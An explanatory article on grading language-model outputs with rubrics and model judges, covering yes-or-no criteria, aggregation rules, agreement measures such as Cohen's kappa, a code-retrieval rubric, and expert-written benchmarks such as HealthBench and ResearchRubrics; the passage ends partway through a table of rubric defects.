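# Rubric-based evaluation of language-model outputs: writing criteria for yes-or-no judging, and how hand-written rubrics compare with learned ones

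## What a rubric is and how agreement with people is measured

A rubric is a written set of criteria for grading a piece of work. Teachers have long used rubrics to mark essays and exam answers. Developers of language models now give one model a request, another model's answer and a rubric, and have it grade the answer. They mostly do this for work that no program can check directly, such as a summary, a research report or a reply to a medical question. People could grade all of it by hand, but that would be slow and expensive. The main questions are how closely the model's grades match those people would give, and whether a written rubric improves the match.

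Suppose someone asks a chatbot to explain to a customer, in at most 50 words, how to reset a home router, and to warn that the reset erases the saved settings. The chatbot answers: "Press the small button on the back of the router for ten seconds, until the lights flash. Then wait two minutes while it restarts." A rubric for this request could hold three criteria:

1. The answer has no more than 50 words.
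2. The answer gives the length of time for which to hold the button.
3. The answer warns that the reset erases the saved settings.

The answer meets the first two criteria and fails the third. A hurried reader might well have passed it, since the instructions are clear and contain no errors.

The model that does the grading is the judge. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) calls grading with a large language model (LLM) "LLM-as-a-judge"; other researchers write "autorater". Each item of the rubric is a criterion. Binary verification means deciding yes or no, with no partial credit, whether an output is correct or meets a criterion. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes open-source grading software with the verdicts MET, UNMET and, for cases such as a missing attachment, "cannot assess".

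The word "rubric" comes from education, where Susan Brookhart defined it as a coherent set of criteria with descriptions of levels of performance on each. Two papers from 2023 did much to bring written criteria and model judges together. *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 a definition of one quality at a time, such as coherence on a scale from 1 to 5, and had the model write its own evaluation steps before scoring a text. On news summaries, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.514 with human ratings, and 0.500 without the self-written steps. Zheng and colleagues built MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, and found that GPT-4 and human graders preferred the same answer in 85% of cases, excluding ties. Developers now use stronger judges, but both designs are still in use.

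### Choices in every rubric

The judge could receive all three router criteria in one prompt and return a single pass or fail, but this would hide how it weighed one criterion against another. Alternatively, the judge could return a verdict on each criterion, and a fixed formula could combine them. Rao and Callison-Burch also put each criterion in a separate call to the judge, because a model that grades several qualities at once may let its judgment of one affect its judgment of the others, which psychologists call the halo effect. This requires one call per verdict, and they needed 5,586 verdicts to grade three AI research assistants on 931 criteria with two judges.

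A closely related distinction is between holistic and analytic rubrics. A judge gives one overall judgment under a holistic rubric and one judgment per criterion under an analytic rubric. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) give the example of an essay, which could get a single score for "quality" or separate scores for "fluency" and "organization". Papers differ somewhat in what they call holistic. Huynh and colleagues follow Brookhart, who calls a rubric holistic if the grader applies all its criteria at the same time, so a set of numbered rules for reaching one verdict would count. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of the field by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), uses the word only for an overall judgment with no breakdown, and treats this more as a forerunner of rubrics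 than as a rubric.

An analytic rubric can still use scales. Chen and colleagues therefore distinguish "atomic" rubrics, in which each criterion is a minimal yes-or-no proposition. A yes-or-no answer isn't enough to make a criterion atomic, because the criterion must also test exactly one thing. Rao and Callison-Burch give the counterexample "The response is accurate and well-written". A judge can answer yes or no, but a no doesn't show which half failed, and neither answer is right for a response that is accurate but badly written.

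A rubric may also be written for a whole task or for a single request. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, place rubrics on a scale from global principles for every input to criteria for one particular input. The first router criterion could be used for any request with that length limit, while the third makes sense only for the router request. Per-request rubrics can name the facts a good answer must contain, but they take far more writing. ResearcherBench, the source of the 931 criteria above, has 65 questions with about 14 criteria each. Per-request rubrics also make scores harder to compare, since meeting seven criteria out of ten may be much easier on one question than on the next.

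*RubricHub* (2026), which presents a large collection of rubrics, divides criteria into those a program can check, such as format or word count, and those that need a language model to judge them, such as tone or depth of reasoning. A program can check the first router criterion.

### From verdicts to one score

Once there are several verdicts, an aggregation rule turns them into one score or decision. Let vᵢ be 1 if the answer meets criterion i and 0 if it does not, let wᵢ be the weight of that criterion, and let n be the number of criteria. The common rules are these:

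- Weighted sum: w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ. Evaluators often divide this by the sum of the weights, so that the result lies between 0 and 1.
- Share met: (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n, which is the divided weighted sum with equal weights.
- All-must-pass: v₁ × v₂ × … × vₙ, which equals 1 only if the answer meets every criterion.

With weights of 1, 2 and 3, the router answer earns 3 of 6 points, or 0.50. Without weights it scores 0.67, because it meets two of the three criteria. It fails if every criterion must be met. Weights can also be negative. Rao and Callison-Burch show a sample rubric for an essay on the Industrial Revolution with 30 points for causes, 30 for effects, 12 for structure, 8 for the role of Britain and a 15-point deduction for errors. An essay that meets all four positive criteria but contains an error scores (80 − 15) / 80, or about 0.81.

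An all-must-pass rule suits outputs that a single fault would ruin, but it also lets a single mistake by the judge fail a good answer. If an answer meets all ten criteria, and the judge is right on each 95% of the time with independent errors, the answer passes only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of the time. Judges often make such mistakes in practice. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, edited correct answers so that each broke exactly one criterion, and had judges check every criterion separately. One judge flagged only the broken criterion in 27% of cases, and a second did so in 34%.

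The choice of weights seems to matter much less. In another test, Qian and colleagues kept the criteria fixed and compared four scoring schemes that differed in their weights and in whether they combined criteria branch by branch. The scores picked the preferred answer in 72.2 to 73.2% of pairs with one judge and in 71.3 to 73.3% with the other. None of the four schemes was an all-must-pass rule, so the test doesn't show how much switching from an average to such a rule would change the results.

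### Who or what wrote the rubric

A hand-written rubric is written by people, often experts in the subject. Physicians, for example, wrote the criteria for HealthBench, a test of medical answers. A generated rubric is written by a model that is given only the request or a description of the task and lists what a good answer should contain. A learned rubric is also written by a model, but it is written or revised to fit human labels, which are people's verdicts, scores or preferences used as the standard for the judge. The model may be given preference pairs, which are two outputs for the same request with the one people preferred marked, and describe what separates the preferred outputs from the others. Or it may be given essays with teachers' scores and revise the criteria wherever the judge's scores differed from the teachers'.

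Surveys tend to group generated and learned rubrics together as automatic. Chen and colleagues list criteria that a model draws from preference pairs under automated construction, alongside checklists that it derives from the instruction, and put revision against human scores under optimization. This grouping is reasonable for a survey of techniques, but it causes trouble in a comparison with hand-written rubrics because learned rubrics use human labels, which carry information about what these particular graders reward, such as whether they punish length or forgive a missing source. If a learned rubric beats a hand-written one, the gain may come mostly from the labels rather than the model's skill at writing criteria, and people who had studied the same labels might have done as well. If a generated rubric loses, that is no evidence that a model would also lose with labels. A single figure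 for "automatic rubrics" averages over these two situations. Learned rubrics, unlike generated ones, also need to be tested on labels that were not used to write them.

Some rubrics fall between hand-written and learned ones. Chen and colleagues list criteria that models extract from reference answers, court judgments and academic survey papers, as well as criteria that a model drafts and experts then correct. A reference answer gives the model one good output in addition to the task, but it doesn't include anyone's verdict on the outputs being evaluated.

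### Measuring agreement with people

Human agreement is how closely a judge's verdicts match human labels, while inter-judge agreement is how closely several judges match one another. Judges can agree with one another and still disagree with people. Rao and Callison-Burch found that their two judges gave the same verdict on 78.5% of the ResearcherBench criteria, but this figure doesn't measure agreement with people. A judge's consistency with itself doesn't guarantee human agreement either, since a judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly consistent. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and found two that reproduced their own verdicts almost perfectly but had a marked preference for answers in one position on the page.

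Percent agreement, which many papers call accuracy or exact match, is the share of items on which the judge and a person give the same label. It is simple to interpret but easy to inflate. If people say yes to 90 of 100 items, a judge that always returns yes agrees with them on 90%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, pₒ, with the agreement to expect by chance, pₑ:

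κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

*Beyond kappa* describes pₑ for yes-or-no labels as the agreement expected if the two raters' labels were unrelated but each rater's overall shares of yes and no stayed the same. It equals the product of the two raters' shares of yes plus the product of their shares of no. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

If people answer yes on 50 of 100 items and no on the other 50, and the judge matches 40 of the yeses and 45 of the noes, then pₒ is 0.85. The judge returned yes 40 + 5 = 45 times and no 55 times, so chance agreement is 0.50 × 0.45 + 0.50 × 0.55 = 0.50. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70.

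If people instead say yes to 90 items, and the judge matches 88 of the yeses and 2 of the noes, observed agreement rises five points to 0.90. But this judge returns yes 96 times, so chance agreement is 0.90 × 0.96 + 0.10 × 0.04 = 0.868. Kappa is therefore 0.032 / 0.132, or about 0.24, almost two thirds lower than before.

Two other measures score yes and no separately. Balanced accuracy averages the share of people's yeses that the judge matched and the share of their noes that it matched. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for yes and no. The F1 score for a label is 2m / (2m + d), where m is the number of matches on that label and d is the total number of disagreements. The table gives all four measures for both cases. Its last column shows how the judge from the first case, which matches 80% of yeses and 90% of noes, would score on the skewed labels of the second.

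| | First case | Second case | First judge on skewed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's labels | 50 yes, 50 no | 90 yes, 10 no | 90 yes, 10 no |
| Labels the judge matches | 40 yes, 45 no | 88 yes, 2 no | 72 yes, 9 no |
| Percent agreement | 85% | 90% | 81% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Macro F1 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.85 |

In the second case, the low kappa reflects a real problem, since the judge missed eight of the ten noes. The scores in the last column are more misleading. The judge recognizes each label as well as before, but its kappa drops from 0.70 to 0.40 and its macro F1 from 0.85 to 0.68, only because noes have become rare. High agreement with low kappa is called the kappa paradox. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* attributes it to outcomes that are very common, or to a rater who strongly favors one outcome. Rao and Callison-Burch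 found it when they compared a judge with human graders on chemistry exams. On one criterion, which nearly every student had met, the judge was right for 93.1% of the answers, but kappa was 0.000.

Researchers deal with the paradox in different ways. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because its labels are skewed by design. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue for balanced accuracy on the ground that people mostly use judges to compare models. Suppose a model's outputs meet a criterion with frequency x, and the judge returns yes to a share r of the outputs that meet it and a share f of those that do not. The judge then reports a frequency of rx + f(1 − x). The reported difference between two models is therefore their true difference times (r − f), and balanced accuracy is (1 + r − f) / 2. A true gap of 10 points between two models appears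 as 7 with the judge of the first case and as less than 2 with the judge of the second.

Collot and colleagues also show that the measures can rank judges differently on real data, using a set of 1,000 outputs of which 8.3% broke a safety policy. One judge caught 76% of the violations and the other 57%. The second had higher accuracy (0.90 against 0.85) and macro F1 (0.71 against 0.68) because it raised fewer false alarms on the many harmless outputs, but the first had higher balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75). Their argument assumes that the human labels are correct. Where people often disagree among themselves, there is a stronger case for kappa, which treats the judge and the person as two fallible raters. Balanced accuracy is also unstable when one label is rare. In the second case, a single extra no would raise it by five points.

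Measured agreement also depends on whether ties are counted. Norman and colleagues report that a judge with 85% agreement on MT-Bench has a kappa of only about 0.48, and they attribute the gap to balanced labels raising chance agreement. That explanation seems doubtful, because 85% agreement on two balanced labels gives a kappa of 0.70, and a third equally common label would lower chance agreement to one third. A more likely cause is that their percentage leaves out the items people called a tie, while their kappa appears to include them. The original MT-Bench results fit this explanation. With ties included, GPT-4 matched human votes 66% of the time and random votes would match 33%, which gives a kappa of 0.49. People matched one another on 63% of votes with ties and 81% without, so GPT-4 agreed with a person about as often as a second person did.

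Researchers use other measures for scores on a scale and for more than two raters. Kendall's tau compares the number of output pairs that the judge and people rank in the same order with the number they rank in opposite orders. Huynh and colleagues chose it because judges often use a narrower range of scores than people do. Quadratic weighted kappa weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a two-point difference counts four times as much as a one-point difference. Krippendorff's alpha extends chance correction to any number of raters and to scales. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) applies alpha to a group of judges and also reports raw agreement, because skewed labels distort alpha just as they do kappa.

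## Three rules for judging retrieved code

A large software project may contain thousands of functions, which are named blocks of code that each do one job. To find the code that causes a bug, programmers can use search tools to retrieve functions that seem to match the bug report. A judge can then decide, yes or no, whether each retrieved function is a good match. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives a hand-written rubric of three rules for this decision. The Salesforce researchers wrote it to train FARE, a pair of judges with 8 billion and 20 billion parameters, on 2.5 million grading examples.

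The examples came from 24 sources. For existing datasets, the researchers based their rubrics on the original annotators' instructions, if there were any, and otherwise wrote their own. The code-retrieval data had no annotators, and its labels came from records of past bug fixes, so the researchers had to write a rubric describing what the existing labels meant.

### Labels taken from bug fixes

On GitHub, a site where developers share code, users report bugs and request features in "issues", and developers propose changes in "pull requests". For *SweRank*, Reddy, Suresh and colleagues (2025) collected 67,341 pull requests from 3,387 Python projects. Each one resolved an issue and also changed the project's tests, which suggests that the developer had checked the fix. The issue's text is the search query. Each function the developer modified is the positive in a separate example, and the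 negatives come from the functions the developer didn't modify.

The researchers then used an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers that a program can compare, to measure how closely each function in the project resembled the issue. They kept a positive only if it ranked among the 20 closest functions, because vague issues otherwise produced noisy pairs. Without this filter, training made their search model worse. They used the 15 unmodified functions closest to the issue as negatives. Positives and negatives are therefore both likely to concern the subject of the issue, so a judge that passed every function on that subject would also pass many of the negatives.

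Reddy and colleagues built these data to train search models. Xu and colleagues turned them into a binary verification task, with the issue as the user's request and the function as the assistant's answer. They labeled positives "Correct" and negatives "Incorrect". These are human labels only indirectly, since nobody judged the functions themselves. Each label records whether one developer changed that function on one occasion.

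### Three rules, one verdict

Slightly reworded, the rules are:

1. Decide whether the function is a relevant candidate for editing, in view of what the user asked for.
2. A function counts as relevant if it needs to be modified to address the issue.
3. Modifying a relevant function need not resolve the issue completely, but it should make progress towards resolving it.

The first rule states the question but doesn't define "relevant", so a judge with only this rule might pass anything on the right subject. The second rule adds a definition. But if a fix takes changes to three functions, changing only one of them leaves the issue unresolved, so a strict judge might reject all three. The third rule prevents this by accepting partial progress. It is there because the data were built with one example for each modified function.

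The judge gives one verdict for the whole list, without weights or an aggregation rule, which makes the rubric holistic in Brookhart's sense. A judge couldn't return a separate verdict on each rule, because the first is a question and the second defines a word in it. Only the demand for progress could be a separate test. The numbers mainly set a reading order and make it easy to refer to a particular rule in an explanation.

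Xu and colleagues also don't state which rule prevails in a conflict. Suppose editing a function would work around a bug but isn't necessary. The definition excludes this function, yet editing it would make progress. The third rule begins with "Modifying a relevant function", so the most natural reading is that it applies only to functions that already meet the definition. Leaving out an order of precedence is common, and a later section covers how this affects judges.

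The same appendix has five rules for a different task, checking an answer against a reference answer. These also begin with the question the judge must answer, whether the two answers are consistent. The judge must then treat the reference as correct, compare only the final answers and ignore errors in the reasoning, and accept different wordings of the same meaning. If a question has several parts, every part must match. Most of these rules cover a case that a careful grader might be unsure about, such as a right answer with faulty reasoning. The code rubric has no such rule for a function that could be changed but doesn't need to be.

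The two rubrics also treat incompleteness in opposite ways. An answer with two of three parts right is incorrect under the reference rules, but a function that supplies one of three necessary changes is correct under the code rules. Both choices make sense because the reference rules apply to a complete answer and the code rules to one piece of a fix. A judge that applied one rubric's treatment of incompleteness to the other task would make systematic errors.

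Xu and colleagues did write something like a rule of precedence for comparing two answers. The judge should choose the answer without errors or, if both contain errors, the one that reaches the right result. A similar clause in the code rubric could have dealt with the workaround.

### One issue, four functions

An invented example shows where the rules are clear and where they are not. A customer of an online shop files this issue: "Discount codes work only if I type the capitals exactly. They should work in any mix of capitals and small letters." A search tool retrieves four functions:

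- `find_discount` looks up the typed code in a table and finds it only if every letter matches exactly. This is the faulty function.
- `apply_discount` runs at checkout. It calls `find_discount` and shows "invalid code" if the lookup finds nothing.
- `test_find_discount` checks that the code "SPRING10" takes 10% off the price.
- `load_discounts` fills the table from a list kept by the staff, which contains "SPRING10" and "Summer5".

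The developer makes `find_discount` convert the typed code to capitals and makes `load_discounts` do the same to the codes in the table. The fix needs both changes because, with only the first, if a customer typed "summer5", the program would search for "SUMMER5" in a table that still contains "Summer5".

All four functions are topically relevant because they deal with discount codes. The checkout function fails under the rubric because nothing in it needs to change, even though the error message the customer sees there may make it look like the best match. Reddy and colleagues show two cases in which a competing search system chose functions where the problem probably appeared rather than where it originated. Reddy, Liu and colleagues (2025), who extended the labeling method to ten programming languages in *SweRank+*, also note that the most obvious function in an error trace is often not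 the source of the bug.

The test also doesn't meet the definition, because the codes would work whether or not anyone changed it. Its label could still be "Correct". The original dataset contains only pull requests that changed test files, and according to its description, every modified function counts as a positive, including tests. The existing test would therefore be a positive if the developer added a line about "spring10" to it, but a negative if the developer wrote a new test instead.

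The third rule is meant for functions like `load_discounts`, but its wording leaves some doubt about whether it applies here. Changing this function alone would make matters worse, because a customer who typed "Summer5" correctly would now get an error. The change makes progress only as part of the whole fix. The judge also sees only the issue and one function, and even an experienced programmer couldn't tell from `load_discounts` alone how the lookup works.

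A more serious problem is that the developer could have fixed the bug in other ways. The lookup could ignore capitals when it compares codes, which would leave the table as it is. Or the checkout function could convert the typed code before it calls the lookup, with the table converted as well. Both fixes work as well as the original one, but they produce different labels:

| Function | Convert in lookup and table | Ignore capitals in lookup | Convert at checkout and in table |
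|---|---|---|---|
| `find_discount` | Correct | Correct | Incorrect |
| `apply_discount` | Incorrect | Incorrect | Correct |
| `load_discounts` | Correct | Incorrect | Correct |
| `test_find_discount` | Incorrect unless edited | Incorrect unless edited | Incorrect unless edited |

No function is "Correct" under all three fixes, so a judge that read the definition strictly could conclude that none of the four *needs* to be modified and reject them all. The definition works only if the judge assumes a particular fix, and the label depends on which fix the developer happened to choose. A judge can therefore have a sound argument for passing `apply_discount` and still be marked wrong.

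Positive labels can also be wrong, because developers sometimes tidy up unrelated code in the same pull request and every function they touch is labeled positive. The similarity filter probably removes many of these, since an unrelated function will rarely be among the 20 closest to the issue. It also removes functions that needed to change but share few words with the issue, which are the hardest for a judge to recognize.

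### What FARE's scores can and cannot show

FARE learns from these prompts by rejection sampling. For each prompt, the current version of the model writes four judgments, each normally an explanation followed by a verdict. A program compares the verdicts with the label, keeps one matching judgment at random and drops the prompt if none match. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the kept judgments and use the updated model for the next batch. They strip the explanation from 40% of the kept judgments for the smaller model and 60% for the larger, so that the model also learns to give a bare verdict. Within each batch, training starts with the prompts on which all four verdicts matched the label and ends with those on which only one did.

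The selection depends only on the verdict, and a yes-or-no verdict can easily be right by luck. A model that tossed a coin would match the label at least once in four tries 94% of the time. When a function is mislabeled, a model that is 90% likely to give the right verdict still has a 34% chance of matching the wrong label at least once in four tries. Training then reinforces the wrong judgment, including its explanation.

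All of this changes the judge but not the rubric. FARE's code rubric is therefore hand-written rather than learned, although the judge that applies it has learned from labels. That training makes the rubric's effect hard to isolate. Every example from this source comes with the same kind of instructions, so the judge could learn from the labels alone which functions developers tend to edit, even if the rules were badly worded.

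Xu and colleagues ran several ablations, experiments that change one part of a method to measure its effect. They varied the share of bare verdicts from 30 to 70%, trained with and without the easy-to-hard order, and compared two ways of handling the larger model's intermediate reasoning. The easy-to-hard order raised the smaller model's score from 53.4 to 58.0 on ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in mathematical solutions. They also tested the finished judges with and without written explanations. None of these experiments reworded or removed a grading rule, and none of the paper's benchmarks measures code retrieval.

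FARE's results are good for its size. On JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can pick the correct answer from a pair, the larger model scored 64.3%, against 59.4% for the model it was trained from. That gain reflects the whole training process, and there is no reason to credit any of it to the three rules. Measuring their effect would require giving the same judge the same functions with and without the definition and the progress rule, preferably with labels from programmers who had considered more than one fix.

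### How far judges and people agree on code

Roberts and Roberts (2025), in *Which Programming Language and Model Work Best ...*, compared judges with people directly, though on a different question. They chose five projects, each in a different programming language, that implement common data structures such as stacks and lists. They ran queries such as "what methods are available for a Stack?" through BM25, which matches words, and through CodeBERT and CodeT5+, which compare embeddings. The two researchers labeled the top ten results for each query as relevant or not, which gave about 290 to 335 results for each pairing of language and search method. Four judges labeled the same results.

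Agreement was poor. Kappa ranged from −0.31 to 0.36 across the 60 combinations of language, search method and judge, and was below zero (worse than chance) in 29 of them. The highest value came from GPT-4o mini on C code retrieved by BM25, but the same judge's kappa was only 0.03 on Python code retrieved by BM25.

The two people didn't agree very well with each other either, giving the same label to 50 to 84% of results. Roberts and Roberts report no kappa for this comparison, but kappa calculated from their counts ranges from 0.02 to 0.50, excluding one case where they appear to have printed the same counts for two languages. The table shows the BM25 results, on which the judges did best.

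| Language | Best judge | Kappa, judge and people | Kappa, two people | Percent agreement, two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | GPT-4o mini | 0.36 | 0.50 | 79% |
| Go | Nova Lite | 0.28 | 0.32 | 68% |
| Java | Nova Lite | 0.27 | 0.33 | 76% |
| Python | Nova Lite | 0.25 | 0.46 | 76% |
| JavaScript | Nova Lite | 0.15 | 0.26 | 84% |

In each language, the two people agreed with each other more than any of the four judges agreed with them. The two people had their highest percent agreement but their lowest kappa on JavaScript, which is another case of the kappa paradox.

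Roberts and Roberts conclude that judges agree with people more when CodeT5+ retrieves the code for Go and BM25 retrieves it for the other languages. The conclusion about Go seems to rest on a mistake. They compare CodeT5+'s best kappa of 0.13 with a BM25 value of 0.10, but their results include a BM25 value of 0.28 from another judge. With that figure, BM25 does better in all five languages.

This study doesn't show that judges can't grade retrieved code. Its four judges were inexpensive models from 2024 and 2025, much weaker than the best available in late 2026, and they weren't given the rule that the people used. The people marked a result relevant if its code or documentation answered the query, and for broad queries they accepted any function belonging to the data structure. The judges received a prompt written for text search, with several grades of relevance, and the researchers counted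 every grade above zero as relevant. This mismatch may explain some of the disagreement. Neither rule resembles FARE's, since a function can answer a question about stacks without needing any change.

Grades between yes and no are one way to handle borderline results. *MediaWiki Code2Code Search* (Tosoni, 2026) describes a search tool for the software behind Wikipedia, in which the query is a piece of code. A result scores 1 if it performs the same task, even in another programming language, and 0.5 if it is a partial solution or contains the wanted logic only as a step in something larger. An irrelevant result scores 0, and the judge can return "null" if the code is too incomplete to assess. Averaged across three judges, 21% of the tool's top ten results were fully relevant and 51% were at least partly relevant. If these grades were converted to yes-or-no labels, counting 0.5 as a yes instead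 of a no would more than double the share of relevant results.

The middle grade didn't remove disagreement. For one query about running extensions, the tool returned helper functions from a test suite. Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2 rated them partly relevant, and Gemini 3.8 Flash rated them irrelevant. The doubt is similar to the one about `test_find_discount`, and Tosoni's scale has no rule about tests. Gemini was stricter in general, rating 39% of the tool's top ten results at least partly relevant, compared with Claude's 60%. Yet all three judges scored the tool above BM25, so differences in strictness didn't change which system scored higher.

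Tosoni reports inter-judge agreement of 0.74, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. To save time and money, Tosoni used no human graders and relied on the close match between judges and people that Zheng and colleagues had found for chatbot answers. Given the low agreement in Roberts and Roberts, this match may not carry over to code.

Human labels for code can be unreliable. Xue, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Retrieval*, cite an estimate that about 51% of the pairs in CoSQA, a human-labeled set of web queries and Python functions, are mismatched when someone checks what the code does. They inspected 80 pairs themselves and found problems in about 60%. Roberts and Roberts used CoSQA in a second experiment, translating 9,021 of its functions into C with a program and having judges label the results. The judges matched the original labels 50 to 54% of the time. Roberts and Roberts considered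 this promising because it was close to the lowest agreement between the two of them, but it corresponds to a kappa of only 0.02 to 0.06. With labels this noisy, the experiment can't show whether the judges or the labels were wrong.

Xue and colleagues label solutions in their own benchmark, COREB, by running tests instead of using judges or human graders. They took problems from programming contests, reworded them so that models couldn't rely on memory, and had two models write solutions in five languages. They then ran each of the 3,414 solutions against the tests for its problem. The 1,065 that passed every test got the label 2, and failed solutions to the same problem got the label 1. Everything else counts as irrelevant. Only a 2 earns credit in scoring, which makes this an all-must-pass rule with test cases in place of criteria. A failed solution therefore scores the same as an unrelated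 one.

These labels show how often resemblance can mislead a search tool. Xue and colleagues used problem descriptions to search for code, and looked at the searches whose top ten results included both a correct and a failed solution. Every search model they tested ranked a failed solution above all the correct ones in more than 55% of these searches.

Running code works well here because a contest problem comes with tests that define a correct solution. Whether a function needs editing is harder to test. One could take a developer's fix, undo the changes to one function at a time and rerun the project's tests. In the discount example, undoing the change to `load_discounts` would break the discount code "Summer5", but a test that covered only "SPRING10" and "spring10" would still pass, so the function would wrongly appear not to need the change.

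## Writing criteria that can be answered yes or no: ResearchRubrics and HealthBench

Someone has to write down what a good medical answer or research report contains, because neither comes with tests the way a programming contest problem does. Each item must be clear enough for a judge to answer yes or no. HealthBench and ResearchRubrics are two large sets of criteria that people wrote for this purpose.

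### How the experts wrote the criteria

HealthBench contains 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians across 60 countries helped to develop it, according to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). Physicians wrote the criteria and gave positive points to those that describe something desirable and negative points to those that describe a fault. For a user with sudden chest pain, a physician might award points for "Tells the user to call emergency services now" and deduct them for "Suggests waiting to see whether the pain passes". Other researchers have since reversed some HealthBench criteria to test judges and rewritten others on which judges disagreed.

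*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains 101 requests of the kind people give to "deep research" tools, which search the web in many steps and then write a long report. Each request has its own 20 to 43 criteria, 2,593 in all. One expert drafted each request and its criteria, then revised them with a colleague until both approved, and a third person made the final changes. The project took more than 2,800 hours, or over an hour per criterion.

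These experts had a strong background in science or engineering and worked only on subjects they knew, but they weren't specialists in each topic. HealthBench's criteria are therefore more likely to represent professional opinion. No model drafted any of the ResearchRubrics criteria, because Sharma and colleagues wanted to avoid anchoring, in which reviewers stay too close to the draft they are reviewing. They didn't measure whether anchoring affects criteria.

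Many criteria cover points that the request doesn't mention but a well-informed reader would expect, such as the side effects of a medical treatment. Weights run from −5 to 5, and the experts called a criterion mandatory if its weight was ±4 or ±5. The judge decides whether the report satisfies each criterion fully (1), partially (0.5) or not at all (0). The score is the weighted sum of these values divided by the total of the positive weights.

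Suppose someone asks whether to replace the gas boiler in a small, poorly insulated house with a heat pump. A report on this invented request could score as follows:

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Points with partial credit | Points without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends either the heat pump or the boiler | 5 | Satisfied | 5 | 5 |
| Compares the yearly running costs of both | 4 | Partially satisfied | 2 | 0 |
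| Explains that poor insulation raises a heat pump's running costs | 3 | Not satisfied | 0 | 0 |
| Gives a source for each price | 2 | Satisfied | 2 | 2 |
| Devotes a section to the history of heating | −2 | Satisfied | −2 | −2 |
| Score (points divided by 14) | | | 0.50 | 0.36 |

The report only half meets a mandatory criterion and still earns half of the points. "Mandatory" here means only that the criterion has a large weight, since the formula has no rule that all mandatory criteria must be met. Removing partial credit makes scoring stricter on requirements, because a half-met requirement earns nothing, but more lenient on faults, because a half-committed fault loses no points.

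### Rules for writing a criterion

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, reproduce a list of writing rules they gave a model. Some of the list seems to come from guidance for human annotators, because it includes the remark that the right number of criteria "varies by accounts and task types". The table shows four of these rules with slightly reworded examples. The last rule is based on a catalogue of defects by Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*.

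| Rule | Bad version | Good version |
|---|---|---|
| Test one thing | Names George Washington as the first US president and says that he served two terms | Two criteria, one for the first president and one for the two terms |
| State the expected answer | Mentions the capital of Canada | Mentions that the capital of Canada is Ottawa |
| Avoid vague words | The response is accurate | The response lists exactly three examples |
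| Need no outside search | Names a 2023 winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics | Names Pierre Agostini, Ferenc Krausz or Anne L'Huillier as a 2023 winner |
| Accept every valid form | Reads the data file with the pandas library | Reads the data file correctly |

A criterion that states the answer and requires no outside search gives the judge what it needs to decide. Shen and colleagues tell their judge to ignore external knowledge, so it can apply the criterion about Canada only if the criterion contains the answer. A judge that used its own knowledge would know the capital of Canada but might be wrong about a recent prize. One of the router criteria at the start, "The answer gives the length of time for which to hold the button," doesn't state the correct time, so an answer of three minutes would meet it. That answer would fail if the criterion were "The answer says to hold the button for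 about ten seconds."

Including an expected answer can also make a criterion too narrow. For example, a response about a router might say to hold the button until the lights flash, which works just as well as the expected answer. Many ResearchRubrics criteria address this by adding a short list of examples in brackets, and the judge is told that such lists are correct but not exhaustive.

Avoiding vague words has a drawback too. "Lists exactly three examples" is easy to check, but an answer can meet it with three irrelevant examples. The criterion about accuracy was hard to judge, but accuracy matters, so a good replacement would name the particular facts the answer must get right.

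Shen and colleagues also advise writing criteria so that a model fails about half of them. This helps separate good answers from weak ones and keeps the labels balanced enough for kappa to be informative. However, a score of 0.5 then partly reflects how hard the authors made the rubric.

A model given these rules may still write poor criteria. In one of Shen and colleagues' examples, a user asks for the shortest possible sales email about a website-speed service. The model's first seven criteria include a 100-word limit. The researchers' method then splits broad criteria into narrower ones, and the list grows to 30. The word limit disappears, and the new items reward an analogy, a case study, an exact dollar figure and a free audit. Two items reward mentioning better search rankings. An email that met most of these criteria would be much longer than the user wanted.

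### Nine kinds of defect

The email rubric's problems are among the nine types of defect that Aich and colleagues derived from experts' comments on 85 rubrics, some of them from ResearchRubrics. To measure the effect of each defect, they took 60 rubrics written by human experts and had a model introduce that defect into half of the criteria. For defects in the weights, they used a formula that moved points from essential criteria to less essential ones.

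They then compared each damaged rubric with the original on 17 measures. One measure, the content validity ratio, uses a panel of five experts simulated by GPT-5.5, who vote on whether a criterion is essential to the task. If n of N experts vote yes, the ratio is (n − N/2) / (N/2), so four votes out of five give 0.6. The table shows effects in standard deviations, with examples adapted from the paper.

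| Defect | Example | Effect on the measures |
|---|---|---|
| Vague language | "The summary is clear and sufficiently detailed" | Slight fall in relevance |
| No means of checking | "Totals are correct", for 30 invoices without an answer key | No effect larger than 0.32 |
| Several requirements in one | A single item for a clear, accurate, concise and engaging summary | Relevance rises by 1.50 |
| Missing criterion | Nothing about the subject line that the user asked for | Coverage of the task's aims falls by 0.38 |
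| Too rigid | One programming library required where several would work | Content validity falls by 2.04 |
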